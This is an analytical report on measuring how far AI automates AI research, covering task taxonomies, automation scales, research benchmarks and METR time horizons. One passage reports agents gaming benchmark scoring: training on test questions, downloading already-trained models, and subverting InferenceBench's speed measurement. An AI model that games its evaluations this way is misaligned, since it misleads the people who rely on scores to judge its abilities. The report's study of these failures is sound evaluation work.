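| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Papers, documentation, informal discussion |

The two lists use the word "design" differently. Owen put coding and debugging under "designing experiments", while the 2026 list puts code under Build and reserves Design for ideas and plans. The 2026 list also covers more of a company's operations, such as keeping a model available to customers. That work hardly came up in the interviews, perhaps because few of the participants had jobs related to it.

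Each category has inputs and outputs, and the output of one can be an input to the next. In Epoch AI's example, the input to Run might be a benchmark with all the software needed to run it, and the output a set of final results. Those results could then become an input to Analyze. Defining inputs and outputs helps separate tasks that would otherwise be hard to tell apart. For example, writing a benchmark's code belongs to Build, running the benchmark belongs to Run, and explaining an unexpected score belongs to Analyze.

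Run has three subcategories:

- Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation while they are in progress, catching problems and getting a run back on course.
- Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large computer clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover from failures.
- Inference reliability engineering means keeping the service that answers users' requests stable and fast.

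Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks, more than four times as many as O*NET's list for computer and information research scientists. They range from writing code for experiments to deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a method for improving a model after its initial training). Someone could be excellent at one of these tasks and have no experience of another.

Denain, Kwon and Ho considered organizing the list by the usual stages of a model's development instead: pre-training on a very large body of data, post-training to shape the model's behavior and skills, and inference, when the finished model answers requests. They rejected this because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear under several stages. Others wouldn't fit any stage, partly because real training processes are more complicated than this sequence suggests. Repetition would also have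 distorted any count, because an agent that learned to write experiment code could have received credit two or three times for the same skill.

Organizing the list by activity also has a drawback. Monitoring a pre-training run that occupies a whole cluster for months falls under the same entry as monitoring a short post-training experiment, although a mistake in the first is far more expensive. If agents take over the small runs years before anyone trusts them with the large ones, the activity will need two entries.

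### When to split a task

Epoch AI split a task if AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

Debugging shows the purpose of the rule. Suppose agents can fix nearly all bugs that produce an error message but almost none of those that change an experiment's results without producing one. A single rating for "debugging" wouldn't describe either kind of work accurately. Splitting it into two entries allows an accurate rating for each.

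However, to decide where to split tasks under this rule, Epoch AI had to guess which ones agents would learn first, which is what the list is meant to help people forecast. If it wrongly expected agents to learn two parts of a task together, the list will not show the difference until someone revises it. Revisions, in turn, make trends harder to interpret. If the count goes from 30 automated tasks out of 60 to 35 out of 70, the share stays at 50%, but the five additional tasks may be newly automated or may only be finer descriptions of old ones. Anyone who tracks the share over time would need to score the earlier models again on the revised list.

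The list also divides work that requires "taste" more finely than other work, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste. The finer division makes it easier to see where they disagree. For example, a forecaster could use the list to say that they expect agents to be good at choosing the next experiment but bad at deciding whether a promising method deserves a hundred times more computing power.

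### The automation scale

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much the authors think current AI systems automate it. The table's last column applies the scale to a hypothetical case, monitoring a training run.

| Rating | Meaning | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
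| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarizes the logs and the engineer looks for problems |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | An agent traces a fault on request and drafts a repair |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the results | An agent watches the run overnight and asks permission to restart it |
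| 5, autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run itself |

The scale describes who does the work and gives little indication of how much time AI saves. Eloundou and colleagues based their exposure scores on a different standard, whether AI could cut the time for a task by at least half. A level 4 task can fail that standard if checking the agent's output takes almost as long as the original work, and a level 2 task might meet it if the assistance removes the slowest step.

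The ratings also don't correspond neatly to benchmark scores. A typical agent benchmark gives an agent a task to do without help, so it tests something close to level 5, or level 4 if a person would review the result. An agent with a low score may still be very useful at level 2 or 3, which was the concern of the participants in 2024 who wanted productivity measurements.

Companies have begun to use this kind of scale to report how much of their work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, describes six levels with nearly the same definitions and cites Anthropic's estimates. According to Anthropic, AI collaborates on or plays a larger role in over 90% of its AI research and development work. AI leads 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026. People still supervise and approve the work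 AI leads, but the 26% figure is already closer to what the two most optimistic participants expected by 2029 than to what the two pessimists expected.

A single percentage for a whole company doesn't show where the automation is. If AI leads 26% of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects. In the first case, people would still do much of each project, while in the second, some projects would have people only as supervisors. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report a level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A common task list would make these reports comparable between companies.

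*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, includes task-by-task ratings of how autonomously AI worked on the project. Core contributors gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2 and never exceeded 3. The 2024 participants expected broadly this order, with implementation ahead of ideas. The raters had the advantage of judging work they had just done, but they rated only one project, which was their own.

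Ratings on the ZGCM-1 scale aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. On the ZGCM-1 scale, level 4 means that AI works independently toward objectives set by people, and level 5 requires it to identify research objectives as well. On Epoch AI's scale, an agent could get a 5 for monitoring training runs without choosing an objective, because choosing objectives is a separate task with its own rating. Combining the ratings without adjusting for this would make the project look less automated than it was.

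### Why counting automated tasks can mislead

Denain, Kwon and Ho hope that an improved version of their ratings could give forecasters a metric to extrapolate, such as the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. But their list doesn't weight tasks by the time they take, so a simple count would treat all sixty-odd tasks as equal.

| Task | Share of working time | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 40% | Yes |
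| Debugging | 25% | Yes |
| Monitoring runs | 15% | Yes |
| Choosing a research question | 4% | No |
| Choosing the next experiment | 4% | No |
| Dividing up computing power | 4% | No |
| Deciding whether to stop a project | 4% | No |
| Deciding whether to scale up a method | 4% | No |

Agents have automated three of the eight tasks, or 37.5%, but those tasks account for 80% of working time. If the list combined all five decisions into a single entry, the count would be three out of four, or 75%, even though the agents did the same work. Counting tasks can also overstate automation. Agents that handled all five decisions and none of the engineering would have automated 62.5% of the tasks but only 20% of working time.

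If engineering is automated first, counting the automated tasks on Epoch AI's list will probably understate the share of research hours affected. The list splits matters of taste into many entries, and the 2024 interviews suggest that planning takes much less time than engineering. The size of the understatement depends on how many entries each kind of work has and how long each takes, and nobody has published the times.

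Averaging the ratings doesn't solve the problem. A job with half its tasks at 5 and half at 0 averages 2.5, and so does a job with half at 2 and half at 3. In the first job, people have almost nothing left to do on half the tasks, while in the second they are still involved in all of them. The steps on the scale are also unequal. Going from 0 to 1 means someone occasionally looks something up, while going from 4 to 5 removes the supervisor.

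Asking researchers how important each task is, as O*NET does, would be an easy improvement. One of Owen's participants described choosing a topic as "such high leverage", but weighting tasks by time would make that choice count for very little. A study would have to report both importance and time to describe the job properly.

Time weights also need a fixed starting date. Suppose agents take over the coding, debugging and monitoring in the example, and the researcher spends the whole week on the five decisions. In the researcher's new schedule, the automated tasks have a weight of zero, so agents appear to have automated nothing. Using the old schedule avoids this problem but leaves out work that agents create, such as checking their results. A useful record would therefore include the time spent on each task before and after agents take over.

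### Missing tasks and untested ratings

A list made by reading and brainstorming will omit some of the tasks people do, and a study of other jobs gives an idea of how many. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations for a project called TaskNet and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). That is about 13 per occupation, while O*NET has 18 or 19 task statements for the average occupation. The researchers say a fuller list can change estimates of an occupation's exposure to AI.

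Interviews also miss some tasks. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that TaskNet's lists matched 75% of O*NET's tasks for the six occupations and 72.5% of the activities in employers' job postings. Some of the unmatched tasks may be obsolete, and others may be so ordinary that nobody thought to mention them. The best check on Epoch AI's list would therefore combine interviews with records of what researchers do. Denain, Kwon and Ho ask AI researchers to correct the list, and suggest classifying logs of AI use at companies, as OpenAI has since done. They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

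Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that companies' internal benchmarks could improve on them. Epoch AI has since tried something similar with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that include graphic design and planning research projects, in which the AI has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% on the grading rubric. When Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

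Epoch AI's staff study AI rather than build it, so the 65% can't replace the ratings on the 2026 list. A rubric score of 65% also doesn't correspond directly to a level on the scale. An agent that does two-thirds of a research plan well might save its user most of a day, or it might leave out the part that makes the plan useful. To rate the task, someone would have to record how long the user takes to turn the agent's draft into a plan the team can use.

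## What the AI research benchmarks cover and what they leave out

The six categories on Epoch AI's list run from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Almost any coding exercise touches several of them, so here a benchmark counts as covering a task only if the agent has to do it and the score depends on how well the agent does it.

A benchmark gets a full rating in a category if it tests the main kinds of work there, a partial rating if it tests some of them, and otherwise none. The ratings ignore scale, so a small exercise can rate as highly as a large one. No developer has rated a benchmark this way. The ratings below are an interpretation of how each benchmark works, and drawing the boundaries differently would change several of them.

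The most important boundary is between Design and Decide. Decide covers only choices between projects, such as which to start, fund or stop. An agent's choices about how to spend its time on a benchmark task count as Design. If they counted as Decide, every benchmark with a time limit would count as a test of managing a research budget.

### Applying the rule to one run

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a language model. The paper includes a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 received a version of Google's small model Gemma-3-4B that had no post-training. It had to raise the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent had ten hours, internet access and one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, but no starting code, training data or recommended settings.

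The task supplied the goal, so the run doesn't test Decide. The agent chose how to pursue the goal. It searched the web, found a dataset of programming problems and picked a fine-tuning method. Worse choices would probably have produced a worse model, so the run partly tests Design. The test is only partial because the agent never had to come up with a question worth studying.

Next, the agent wrote a training script with a filter to keep HumanEval's own problems out of the training data. The score depends on both the script and the filter. A broken script produces no trained model, and a run gets the untrained model's score if the benchmark's judge, another language model, finds that the agent trained on test questions. PostTrainBench gets a full rating for Build because the agent has to produce both parts of Build, code and datasets.

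The agent then started training on 203,178 examples, a job that needed almost 15 hours. The command timed out after nearly six hours, more than half of the agent's time, with 38% of the training done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished. This episode tests Run, since an engineer who had checked the progress bar early would have saved several hours. The rating is partial because the agent was looking after one job on one chip, with no cluster to repair and no customers waiting.

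The first evaluation crashed because a file was missing. The agent diagnosed the problem and downloaded the file, which is debugging and belongs under Build. The model then scored 28.7%, up from zero on a small initial sample. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained it again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The agent had to notice the improvement but didn't have to explain it, so PostTrainBench does not count as covering Analyze. It does not count as covering Communicate either, because the agent submits a model and no report.

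### What the scores measure

PostTrainBench has 28 exercises like this one, one for each pairing of four small models with seven tests, which range from competition mathematics to creative writing. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The models averaged 7.5% without post-training, and the versions that their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%.

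The 51.1% serves as a human baseline, but each side had an advantage. The developers' teams had far more computing power, but they were making general assistants, while each agent had only one test to aim at. On function calling, which requires a model to write a correct request to another program, one agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

The best agent's average also reflects less research skill than it seems to. Rank and colleagues weight each test in inverse proportion to the gap between the scores of the developers' versions and the untrained models. The gap is 27.5 points in competition mathematics and 83.5 in function calling, so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much as one gained in function calling. Even so, function calling accounts for about 35% of the best agent's gain over the untrained models. Another quarter or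 so comes from multiple-choice science questions, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the 25% that random guessing would give.

Untrained models often fail to answer in the required format, so they can score worse than guessing. Rank and colleagues found that showing these models a few worked examples, without training them, raised their average score to 18.1%. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the required format.

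*InferenceBench* (2026) tests a later stage of development, in which a finished model answers users' requests. The agent gets a model, one H100 GPU and two hours to set up a server that runs the model as fast as possible. The score is the speedup over a simple PyTorch version. The server must keep at least 95% of that version's accuracy on 500 questions, and a judge must find no cheating. A run that fails either check, or leaves no working server, scores 1, meaning no speedup.

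InferenceBench compares agents with standard serving software on its default settings and with simple programs that search for better settings. It has no human baseline.

| Method | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| Best automatic search | 11.53× |
| Random search | 10.20× |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08× |
| Best default settings | 4.05× |

The search programs had some help, because people had already chosen the serving software and the settings to vary. But the agents could look up the same settings and had the same two hours. A random search tries settings, measures each and keeps the fastest, without interpreting anything. If that is enough to beat every agent, the score can't depend much on interpretation, so InferenceBench gets no credit for Analyze.

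The agents in InferenceBench mentioned most of the relevant techniques but rarely tested them. The median run tried one set of non-default settings. Only 117 of the 180 runs passed both checks, and some agents found a fast configuration and then broke it. If each run were scored on its best valid server instead of its last one, Claude Opus 4.6's score would rise from 3.89× to 7.77×. InferenceBench therefore tests part of Run, since an agent has to leave behind a server that works.

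*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these benchmarks that grades the stages of an experiment separately. It contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers presented at two leading AI conferences. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant parts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question. A language model grades the design, code and conclusion against those of the original paper, and a separate program checks whether the code runs.

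In EXP-Bench's early results from 2025, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, scored about 20% on each of the three graded parts but completed only 0.5% of experiments correctly with working code. The models tested are long out of date, but the gap between those scores is still relevant because a real experiment usually needs every part to be right at once. An agent might also lose credit on EXP-Bench for a sound design that differs from the paper's.

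Three other benchmarks often come up in discussions of automated research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's RE-Bench as seven research-engineering problems that agents and human experts work on under time limits. It describes MLE-bench as 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. MLE-bench uses the competitions' own metrics, so agents' scores can be compared with those of the human entrants. In the third benchmark, PaperBench, agents reproduce published research. Kon and colleagues say it concentrates on well-defined parts of the process, such as running documented scripts and doing standard analyses.

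The table applies the rule to all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| MLE-bench | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| PaperBench | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| EXP-Bench | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
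| PostTrainBench | None | Partial | Full | Partial | None | None |
| InferenceBench | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |

Only one of the 36 ratings is full, and every benchmark tests some of Build and Run. The partial ratings under Design aren't all equivalent, because EXP-Bench grades the design itself, while the others reward a good design only if it leads to a good result. RE-Bench's row combines seven problems that may differ from one another.

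Looser category boundaries would make coverage look much better. If managing a time limit counted as Decide, and comparing two scores counted as Analyze, PostTrainBench would cover five of the six categories without testing anything new. Claims about which stages a benchmark includes can also overstate coverage. For example, *SciDER* (Lin, Luo et al., 2026) describes AIRS-Bench as covering the entire research lifecycle in 20 tasks, with no starting code. Under the rule, AIRS-Bench would get credit for a stage only if its score depended on that stage.

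### The missing tasks

The largest gap is in Decide. None of the six benchmarks requires an agent to choose a research direction, although other tests come closer. AI-Idea-Bench, which Lin and colleagues used to evaluate their own system, compares agents' proposed research directions with 3,495 published papers. This tests whether an agent can come up with a plausible idea, but a research manager usually has too many of those and has to pick the two or three that deserve a team for the next six months.

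FrontierML, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents more freedom within a project. It has 25 challenges, and agents get 12 hours and access to H100s to develop their own experiments and measures of success (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). All five models tested fell short of the benchmark's target. Kirgis and colleagues went further by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but the questions still came from people.

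Dividing computing power and staff among projects is a clearer gap, since none of the evaluations in Kirgis and colleagues' overview tests it. A time limit makes an agent ration its own time, but an agent with one chip and one goal never has to decide whether to take a chip from another team. That decision involves comparing projects with different goals and dealing with the people who lose out.

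The overview contains no test of deciding whether to stop a project either. Agents often abandon an approach during a benchmark run, but the run continues until the time is up. Evaluators could use a company's old records to show an agent the state of a project after, say, three weeks, ask whether to continue, and compare the answer with how the project turned out. But such records show outcomes only for projects that continued, so nobody could say whether an agent was right to want to save a project that the company had canceled.

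Under Run, benchmarks test how well agents monitor training, but only on short jobs. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that post-training is more than a coding problem, because an agent has to keep training jobs stable and track its experiments for many hours. PostTrainBench requires this for up to ten hours. A training run that lasts for weeks can go wrong slowly, and whoever monitors it has to decide whether an odd training curve justifies an expensive restart.

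None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can keep a large cluster healthy. InferenceBench explicitly excludes work across several GPUs or machines. Even a realistic simulation of a cluster would need to include hardware faults, competing jobs and incomplete logs, and might take more work to build than most of the benchmarks described here.

Benchmarks now cover more of the work of serving models to users. *ServerBench* (2026) extends InferenceBench to sessions in which later requests depend on earlier responses. It scores agents on revenue relative to cost, with a requirement on response time, so the score reflects operating choices as well as code. SWE-Serve tests whether agents can add production features to SGLang, an existing serving program. These benchmarks partly cover this side of Run, although being on call for a service is a different job from building it.

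Communication has some coverage outside the six benchmarks. MLR-Bench takes 201 topics from research workshops and has a language model grade complete manuscripts as well as individual stages of the research. This tests writing papers, but not giving a colleague feedback, reporting that a project is late or getting two teams to agree on a shared piece of code. Coordinating people is missing altogether, as it was from most of the economy-wide benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped.

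Some of the missing tasks will probably matter more than others. Agents might need to communicate less than people do, but they would still have to share a limited number of chips, so someone or something would have to allocate computing power and stop weak projects however the research was organized.

### Working conditions

Even when a benchmark covers a task, it usually tests a simpler version of it. The table shows the three benchmarks whose conditions are easiest to compare.

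| Benchmark | Starting code | Hardware | Goal | Feedback during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | A paper's code with parts removed | Four A40 GPUs | Answer a given question by a given method | The experiment's own output |
| PostTrainBench | None | One H100 for 10 hours | Raise one test score | A script that reports the score |
| InferenceBench | None | One H100 for 2 hours | Raise one measure of speed | A script that reports the speed |

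Starting without code can be harder than starting with it for a small project, but the agent doesn't have to understand a million lines written by other people and can't break anything that another team relies on. EXP-Bench is more realistic in this respect because it uses real research code. Similarly, *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

Cost explains much of the enormous difference in computing power. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so one full pass through PostTrainBench's 28 exercises costs up to about $840 in GPU time. If each exercise instead used a thousand H100s for a week, a single attempt at one exercise would cost $420,000 at the lower price, and all 28 would cost nearly $12 million. Few developers outside the largest companies could pay for that once, let alone for every new model.

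Small experiments may still fairly test some skills, such as debugging, because a bug in a training script is often the same on one chip or a thousand. Other problems appear only at scale, such as machines getting out of sync or a method helping small models but not large ones. A benchmark that runs on one GPU can't test whether an agent would anticipate these problems.

PostTrainBench and InferenceBench also give the agent an unusually clear goal, because it knows which number to raise and can measure it at any time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't work this way when choosing a hypothesis or deciding what evidence would settle a question, because there is no number to raise until someone has made those choices.

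Feedback also arrives quickly. An agent can change a server's settings and measure the speed within minutes, while a company that changes its pre-training data may not know for months whether the change helped. Slow feedback leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake, so success on tasks with fast feedback probably overstates how well an agent would do on tasks with slow feedback. However, more time doesn't always help. On InferenceBench, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a speedup of 3.37× in two hours and 3.24× in eight. With more time, agents had more opportunities to break a working server or to cheat.

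Most benchmarks also erase the agent's memory between tasks, whereas researchers learn from one project to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their files and history with copies that started afresh on each task. The agents with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Starting afresh therefore seems to slow agents down more than it lowers the quality of their final results, at least on tasks that last about half an hour. A researcher's memory of a failed six-month project could matter much more, but tasks this short can't test that.

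Instructions can matter as much as any of these conditions. In one InferenceBench experiment, agents had to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, keep a log and save the last 15 minutes for checking. This procedure didn't tell them which settings to try, but Claude Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, and it passed 11 of 12 runs instead of five. A company that uses agents every day would presumably write such instructions, so in this case the original test understated what the agent could contribute at work.

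### How cheap scoring shapes the benchmarks

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the main reasons for scoring benchmarks automatically are that the results are objective, repeatable and cheap to produce in large numbers. But developers can then include only tasks for which they can define success in advance. A program can measure a server's speed within seconds, whereas several experts might need a week to judge whether a company was right to cancel a project, and they might disagree.

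Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds that the most consequential AI research takes place inside a few companies, where outsiders can't see much of it. A university group that wants to test how agents allocate a computing cluster has neither the cluster nor a record of how anyone has allocated one. It does have public models, public test questions and perhaps a few GPUs, and PostTrainBench is built from these.

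Benchmarks attract more work on the tasks they measure. Several groups have built systems that raise scores on PostTrainBench, including AutoTrainess, which organizes planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit workflows. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate post-training tasks in large numbers and use agents' attempts at them as training data, which is easier to do when the tasks are easy to score.

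Agents may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of work that benchmarks already test. If so, the trend in scores will overstate progress on everything else. The size of this effect depends on how well skills transfer from one kind of work to another, which Epoch AI considers an open question, particularly for tasks whose results are hard to check. Practicing post-training might make models better at planning research in general, or mostly better at post-training small models.

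Ease of checking also affects which work companies can automate. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, concludes that greater autonomy is more credible where results are executable and quick to verify. It finds that current systems are much weaker at validating results and rejecting poor directions. So the tasks that benchmarks leave out are probably among the last that agents will take over, and leaving them out harms a forecast more than leaving out an equally large random set of tasks would.

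Agents also look for ways around automatic scoring. Developers can keep the scores trustworthy, but a script alone is not enough. On PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a model that its developers had already post-trained. On InferenceBench, one server's measured speed was 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second, which meant that the agent had subverted the measurement. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers when it needed 121.6. The judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs for breaking the rules. When people reviewed 50 runs, they found one violation that the judge had missed and no false accusations.

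### The case for narrow benchmarks

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody designed these benchmarks as samples of a researcher's job. Rank and colleagues call post-training a "central yet tractable component" of AI development, and chose it partly because standard tests can measure improvement. A narrow test under fixed conditions lets people compare newer models with older ones. It can also reveal a specific weakness. InferenceBench showed that agents knew the right techniques but experimented badly, which a broad test with one overall grade could easily have hidden.

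METR (2026) makes a similar case for some public challenges, citing the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model to a set level of performance as fast as they can. METR considers such a challenge especially useful if the task corresponds to real AI research, many people have worked on it for long enough to show how much effort progress takes, and agents can compete under comparable conditions. Researchers can then judge an agent's contribution against the history of human records. An improvement that would have taken people months means more than one they would have found in an afternoon, but most benchmarks can't measure the difference.

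This defense works well for benchmarks whose developers make limited claims, but less well for EXP-Bench, which Kon and colleagues present as a test of end-to-end research experiments even though it supplies the question and an outline of the method. Rank and colleagues also hope that PostTrainBench will help track the automation of AI research, and for that purpose it matters how much of AI research consists of post-training small models to pass a single test.

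A stronger defense of the benchmarks is that a narrow test may still predict performance on work it leaves out, as personnel psychologists point out. Epoch AI finds that models' scores are highly correlated even across benchmarks in different fields, though this may not hold for research decisions.

Agents' rankings on two engineering benchmarks give some reason to doubt how well either one represents AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on PostTrainBench and eighth of 15 on InferenceBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came eleventh on PostTrainBench and first on InferenceBench. Some of this difference is noise, because each agent made only a few attempts, and some reflects Opus 4.6's tendency to break servers that had worked. Still, the two models changed order even though both benchmarks use the same chip and have a clear goal and quick feedback.

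## The tasks behind METR's time horizons

PostTrainBench reports a percentage and InferenceBench a speedup, so their scores can't be combined into one trend. METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of each task as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*. Because forecasters rely on it so much, it matters a lot how closely METR's tasks resemble AI research.

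### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began by timing skilled people on the tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each agent:

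P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability is 50%.

Take a hypothetical agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. The curve gives it these chances:

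| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is typical of real agents, whose 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

METR (2026) explains that an agent's time horizon measures how much human labor it can replace, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon is also more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another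 third and had mixed results on the rest. So something other than length decides the outcome of most of these tasks, and an agent's horizon depends on which tasks METR includes.

### What the suite contains

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Length for people | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as choosing a file or completing a word of code |
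| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial program run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

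According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR assembled its task suite to indicate which AI research tasks agents could help with. But only 4% of the tasks come from a benchmark of AI research. HCAST adds other machine-learning problems, cybersecurity exercises, and tasks that involve looking up facts on Wikipedia. The 66 shortest tasks serve mainly to measure old models such as GPT-2, and every model since GPT-4 has passed nearly all of them.

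Kwa and colleagues weighted each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This keeps near-duplicates from dominating the results, but the weights don't reflect how researchers spend their time. Most of the suite would fall under "Build" on Epoch AI's list. Each task comes with a goal, so the suite doesn't test "Decide", and no task involves working with another person or agent.

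In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73, all from HCAST, and removing 15 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). HCAST therefore supplies between 68% and 75% of the new suite, depending on which tasks METR removed. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths in the whole suite are expert estimates. The figure for the original suite was about 12%.

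The new tasks changed the results even though they were the same kind of work. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

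### The highest estimates

The table gives 50% horizons for some of the models that METR measured with the larger suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026). METR published the other four estimates before it corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
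| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than 12 times the bottom. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and the suite was running out of them. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Companies have since released stronger models, so METR can no longer use the suite to tell the best agents apart.

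In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

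### Messier tasks

METR has studied how its tasks differ from real work. Kwa and colleagues note that a program scores every task, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and few tasks penalize a single mistake or require the agent to ration a scarce resource. AI research often has none of these simplifications. For example, a mistake in a large training run wastes computing power.

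To measure the effect, three people rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, each worth one point. These include whether a task comes from real life, whether the agent can make irreversible mistakes and whether it has to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

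Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. If this continued in a straight line, an agent's success rate on a research paper with a messiness score of 9 would be about 47 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. But no task in the suite is that messy, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

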